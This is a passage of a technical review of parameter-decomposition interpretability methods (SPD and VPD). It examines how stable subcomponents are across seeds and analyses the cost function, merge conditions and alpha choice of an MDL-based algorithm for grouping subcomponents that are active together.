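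Vigouroux and Sharkey found much better agreement on a narrow task. They decomposed the same language model with two different seeds, looking only for the mechanisms that complete "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The v vectors of matching subcomponents were very similar between the two runs. The u vectors agreed well overall, but less so in the query and key matrices. This may be because attention scores depend only on how the two matrices' outputs overlap, so part of a query subcomponent's output can change without affecting the scores on these prompts.

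Another stability check was to decompose the two prompts separately and compare the results with the joint decomposition. Of the 77 joint subcomponents, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate decompositions.

The contrast with the full decomposition may be partly due to the task. Two short prompts produce only a handful of activation vectors at each matrix, and the v vectors mainly have to distinguish these. Two runs could therefore produce similar v vectors more easily than similar directions that have to work for all text. Vigouroux and Sharkey compared their scores with those of an untrained decomposition, but that comparison doesn't correct for this effect.

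### A fair comparison for always-needed blocks

For an always-needed block, low agreement between individual pieces can be harmless. Any invertible matrix Q can mix the pieces without changing their sum, so two runs with different seeds may recover the same block but split it along different directions. The table shows how similar the best-matching pieces of an identity matrix would be if both runs recovered it perfectly but split it along random perpendicular directions (own calculation).

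| Rank of the identity | Similarity of v vectors | Similarity of whole pieces | Similarity of the sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 768 | 0.12 | 0.015 | 1 |

For a 768-dimensional identity, a perfect result would score about the same as VPD's untrained subcomponents. Large blocks that are always needed therefore score badly on the usual measure, even when they are completely stable.

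This is unlikely to explain much of VPD's low average. The model uses 205 subcomponents per position, so at most 227, about 2 percent of those alive, can be in use at 90 percent or more of positions (own calculation). Most of the disagreement must come from less frequent subcomponents. For the same reason, we can learn almost nothing from the average about whether the constant ones are stable.

For a fair comparison between seeds, the researcher should add up the pieces of a block before comparing them. The sum should include only the subcomponents that the model needs at nearly every position, because faithfulness makes the sum of all the subcomponents of a matrix nearly the same for every seed. The cutoff for "nearly every position" could affect the result if some pieces fall just below it. To avoid a cutoff, the researcher could instead multiply each subcomponent by its importance on a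 given input, add up the results and compare these sums between seeds for the same input.

Differences in directions that rarely appear in the data shouldn't count for much either. Bushnaq and colleagues compare attention heads using a suitable measure. It flattens two matrices into vectors and calculates their cosine similarity, giving more weight to the directions in which the activations vary most. Applying it to the sums from two seeds would show whether both runs found the same block, even if they divided it differently.

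The comparison of groups in the table of seed results comes closest to this, and grouping raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. But those groups cover the whole decomposition, not just the constant blocks, and two runs can also group subcomponents differently, so the result doesn't show how stable the constant blocks are.

The two attention subcomponents that are important at 96.7 and 99.8 percent of positions would be easier to check. They are in different matrices, and each appears to be the only nearly constant subcomponent in its matrix. If so, Q has no other constant subcomponent to mix either of them with, and both should reappear individually with every seed. The five runs needed for this test already exist, but Bushnaq and colleagues report only averages over all subcomponents.

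## Grouping components that are active together

A researcher has to know which rank-one subcomponents belong to an always-needed block before comparing that block across seeds. SPD and VPD return these subcomponents ungrouped, so someone would have to group the 768 subcomponents of a 768-dimensional identity before it counted as one mechanism.

Bushnaq and colleagues grouped SPD's pieces by eye, but they noted that networks more complex than their toy models would need an explicit algorithm. The VPD paper provides one.

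### The cost of a grouping

The algorithm first rounds every causal importance, so that values above 0.01 become 1 and the rest become 0. A group is in use at a position if any of its subcomponents is. If there are k groups, and group i is in use at sᵢ positions and contains rᵢ subcomponents, the cost of the grouping is

L_MDL = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

The formula uses the number of subcomponents in a group as a proxy for the group's rank. It is almost the same as APD's description length, but the rank term has a different justification. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine two readers. One reads a description of a whole dataset and receives the full list of groups, including their weights, at the start, so naming a group afterwards takes log₂ k bits each time. The other reads a description of a single input and has no list, so the description must include the weights of every group in use. The setting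 α determines how much the second reader's needs count.

If α were taken literally, it would be very large. A rank-one piece of a 768×768 matrix contains 1,536 numbers, or about 24,600 bits at 16 bits each, while naming one of 10,000 groups takes 13.3 bits. Two pieces would then merge only if both were in use at more than 99.9 percent of the positions where either was (own calculation). In practice, α is set to favor larger or smaller groups.

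### Merging step by step

The algorithm builds the groups from the bottom up:

1. Each subcomponent starts as its own group.
2. For every pair of groups, the algorithm counts the positions at which both are in use.
3. It calculates how much each possible merge would change the total cost. With VPD's 9,972 alive subcomponents, there are almost 50 million pairs at the start (own calculation).
4. It ranks the merges from best to worst and picks one at random, strongly favouring the top of the list. The best five merges share 63 percent of the probability (own calculation).
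5. It repeats this until only one group is left. It then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the cost and keeps the groups from that point.

Step 4 includes a random choice because always taking the best merge could lead to a poor grouping that no single further merge would improve.

The paper's notation is inconsistent in a way that affects reimplementation. It defines sᵢⱼ as the number of positions at which both groups are in use, but its formula for the cost of a merge works only if sᵢⱼ counts the positions at which at least one is. Under the stated definition, merging two groups that are never in use together would appear to remove their whole cost (own calculation).

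### When a merge lowers the cost

Suppose groups A and B are both in use at b positions, only A at a further n_A positions, and only B at n_B. Merging them saves one label at each shared position. But wherever only A is in use, the description now has to include B's pieces too, and the other way round. With many groups, the merge lowers the cost if

b log₂ k > α (n_A r_B + n_B r_A)

(own calculation).

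If the network needs two pieces on every input, neither is ever used without the other, so the right-hand side is zero. Merging them saves log₂ k bits per input for any α, or 13.3 bits with 10,000 groups. Merging in each further always-needed piece saves about the same amount. The algorithm can therefore reassemble an always-needed block of any rank, and it should do so early, because no other merge of two single pieces saves more.

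It will also merge unrelated pieces that are always needed, as APD's formula would. In VPD's language model, merging the two nearly constant attention subcomponents in the second layer would save at least 12.8 bits per position at α = 1 (own calculation). This merge makes sense because the two work together. One belongs to the query matrix and the other to the key matrix, which together help determine how much each position attends to earlier ones. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the two subcomponents interact most strongly over short distances, and that ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduces attention to recent tokens in several attention heads. But a key-matrix subcomponent in the fourth layer would join the same group because it is also important on almost every token, even though it can't affect attention in the second layer.

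### What an always-active group absorbs

An always-active group can also absorb a piece that the network uses on only a fraction f of inputs. The merge saves a label and a separate copy of the piece's cost on those inputs, but the piece then adds α on every input. Merging lowers the cost if

f > α / (log₂ k + α)

which is 7 percent for k = 10,000 and α = 1 (own calculation). The rank of the always-active group doesn't appear in this condition, so a large group absorbs new pieces as easily as a small one.

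Several subcomponents in the language model are above this limit. An attention key subcomponent in the second layer is important on 16 percent of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and newlines. A value subcomponent in the fourth layer is important on more than 25 percent, mainly delimiters and common words such as "and" and "the". At α = 1, both would join the always-active group. Keeping the first out requires an α above 2.5, and the second at least 4.4 (own calculation).

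Absorbing the first of these would hide a finding that Bushnaq and colleagues made by studying it separately. The nearly constant query subcomponent also interacts with this key subcomponent, and together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. The query subcomponent is active almost everywhere, but this interaction happens only when there is a boundary token to attend to. A merged group would count as active at every position, so the description would omit this condition. The algorithm also assigns each subcomponent to exactly one group, so it can't show that one query subcomponent takes part in two behaviours.

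Mechanisms with several pieces are less easily absorbed into the always-active group than those with only one. Suppose ten pieces are always in use together, at 20 percent of positions. Merging each piece with the other nine saves more than adding it to the always-active group. Once merged, the ten would be absorbed into that group only if they were in use at more than 43 percent of positions (own calculation, again for α = 1).

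In the small toy model with a hidden identity, the correct grouping has six groups, one for each column of W and one for the identity's two pieces. At α = 1, this grouping takes 1.93 bits per input, but putting all seven pieces in one group takes only 1.58. At α = 2, the correct grouping takes fewer bits, 2.64 compared with 3.17 (own calculation).

### Choosing alpha

To help choose α, Bushnaq and colleagues use the condition for merging two equally common rank-one pieces, which with many groups is the same as for APD's formula. If c is the share of one piece's uses at which the other is also in use, merging lowers the cost when

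α < (c / (1 − c)) × (log₂ k / 2)

A researcher can therefore choose how large c must be before two pieces merge and calculate α from that. According to the paper's contributions statement, the developers chose α this way. Their description of the algorithm gives the rounding threshold of 0.01 and the decay rate of 0.2 for the random choice, but no value for α, so the examples here use 1 only as an illustration.

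The table shows what different thresholds mean for an always-active group when k is 10,000 (own calculation).

| Share of joint use at which equally common pieces merge | α | Frequency at which an always-active group absorbs a single piece |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1 | 7% |
| 50% | 6.6 | 33% |
| 75% | 20 | 60% |
| 90% | 60 | 82% |
| 95% | 126 | 90% |

The last column is always lower than the first. Even with a threshold of 90 percent joint use, the always-active group absorbs unrelated components used at more than 82 percent of positions.

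The cost also doesn't correct for chance overlap. If the network uses each of two unrelated pieces at half of all positions, each will be in use at half of the other's positions by chance, and the two would merge at any α below 6.6. Two unrelated pieces each used at 1 percent of positions would need 13 times their chance overlap to merge even at α = 1 (own calculation). Joint use is therefore good evidence that rare pieces are connected, but weak evidence that frequent ones are.

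Rare pieces have a different problem. Every merge slightly shortens the labels of all the other groups, which the rule for α does not account for because it treats log₂(k − 1) as equal to log₂ k. With 205 subcomponents active per position, the shorter labels save about 0.03 bits per position, which can outweigh the cost of merging two very rare pieces that are never active together. At α = 1, such a merge lowers the total cost if the two are active at less than about 3 percent of positions combined (own calculation). Giving common groups shorter labels and rare groups longer ones would largely remove this incentive.

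A high α reduces both kinds of false merge, but it can break up a real block. In a planted identity, some directions may carry so little signal that the network needs their pieces at only half of all positions. With the 90 percent threshold, the algorithm would leave these pieces out of the identity's group. At α = 1 it would include them, along with many pieces that don't belong there. No single α fixes both problems, because the cost depends only on when pieces are in use, not on what they compute.

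The rounding threshold also affects the grouping. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.02 at every position counts as always in use, so it would join the always-active group even if it hardly affects the output. Bushnaq and colleagues asked a language model to spot the text that didn't belong with a subcomponent's other examples, and the model scored much higher once they ignored importances below 0.1. The same cutoff might also give cleaner groups, though they don't report trying it.

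### Limits of grouping after training

Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not sweep α particularly carefully because single subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret. They caution that their groups may not be the best ones.

They also point out that the algorithm compares importances only at the same position in the text, while some mechanisms work across positions. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Its query and key pieces may never be important at the same position, so the algorithm would have no basis for grouping them. This problem doesn't affect mechanisms that are always needed, because their pieces are in use at every position. The algorithm is therefore more likely to put too many pieces in a group that is always active and too few in a group that works across positions.

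Grouping subcomponents only after training can also make a mechanism look active more often than it would if VPD had trained them as one component. VPD's masks scale each unimportant subcomponent separately, but if two of them belong to one rank-two component, scaling both by the same factor would be enough. Suppose that on some input one subcomponent raises a neuron's input by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. Scaling both together changes nothing, but scaling only one changes the neuron's input, so VPD may have to mark both as important. This should matter little for a block that every input needs, since its subcomponents ought to have an importance near 1 anyway.

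Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this extra strictness causes substantial problems in practice. They suggest that a future method could group subcomponents during training and use the groups when choosing masks. That might also help with high-rank blocks. The importance and frequency penalties currently apply to each subcomponent separately, and grouping subcomponents after training can't restore any that the penalties have already removed.

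### How little the published interpretation relies on groups

Most of the published analysis uses single subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they used clustering "only rarely", and their main example is how the language model closes an angle bracket. The graph for this contains 158 subcomponents, and they mention two groups when discussing it. One group has subcomponents in the value matrices of the second and third layers, all important mainly on opening angle brackets. The other has four subcomponents that respond to several kinds of opening mark. Neither is an always-active block, so these examples don't show how the algorithm handles one.

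They didn't need groups to edit the model either. They found six subcomponents in one matrix that were active specifically on the first character of emoticons, so these were natural candidates for a group. But changing just one was enough to make the model much more likely to complete emoticons as surprised faces. In *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project that used the same model and decomposition, fine-tuning improved as soon as the author switched to a single subcomponent associated only with German. These results show that single subcomponents can be useful for specialised behaviour. They provide little evidence about a single subcomponent of an always-needed block, because its direction may be arbitrary.

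The groups also appear in a preliminary study of how subcomponents interact inside the neuron layers. Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how often two subcomponents of an input matrix contribute strongly to the same neurons at the same position, then sorted the subcomponents by group. Many of the strong interactions were within groups. Most of the others came from a few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything, as the researchers would expect of subcomponents that are almost always active. Some of the agreement between the groups and the interactions is built in, because both measures depend partly on subcomponents being active together.

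The second layer had particularly many interactions, which the paper describes as a possible sign that its decomposition is "somewhat pathological". That layer also contains the two nearly constant attention subcomponents, the best-studied frequently active pieces in the model.
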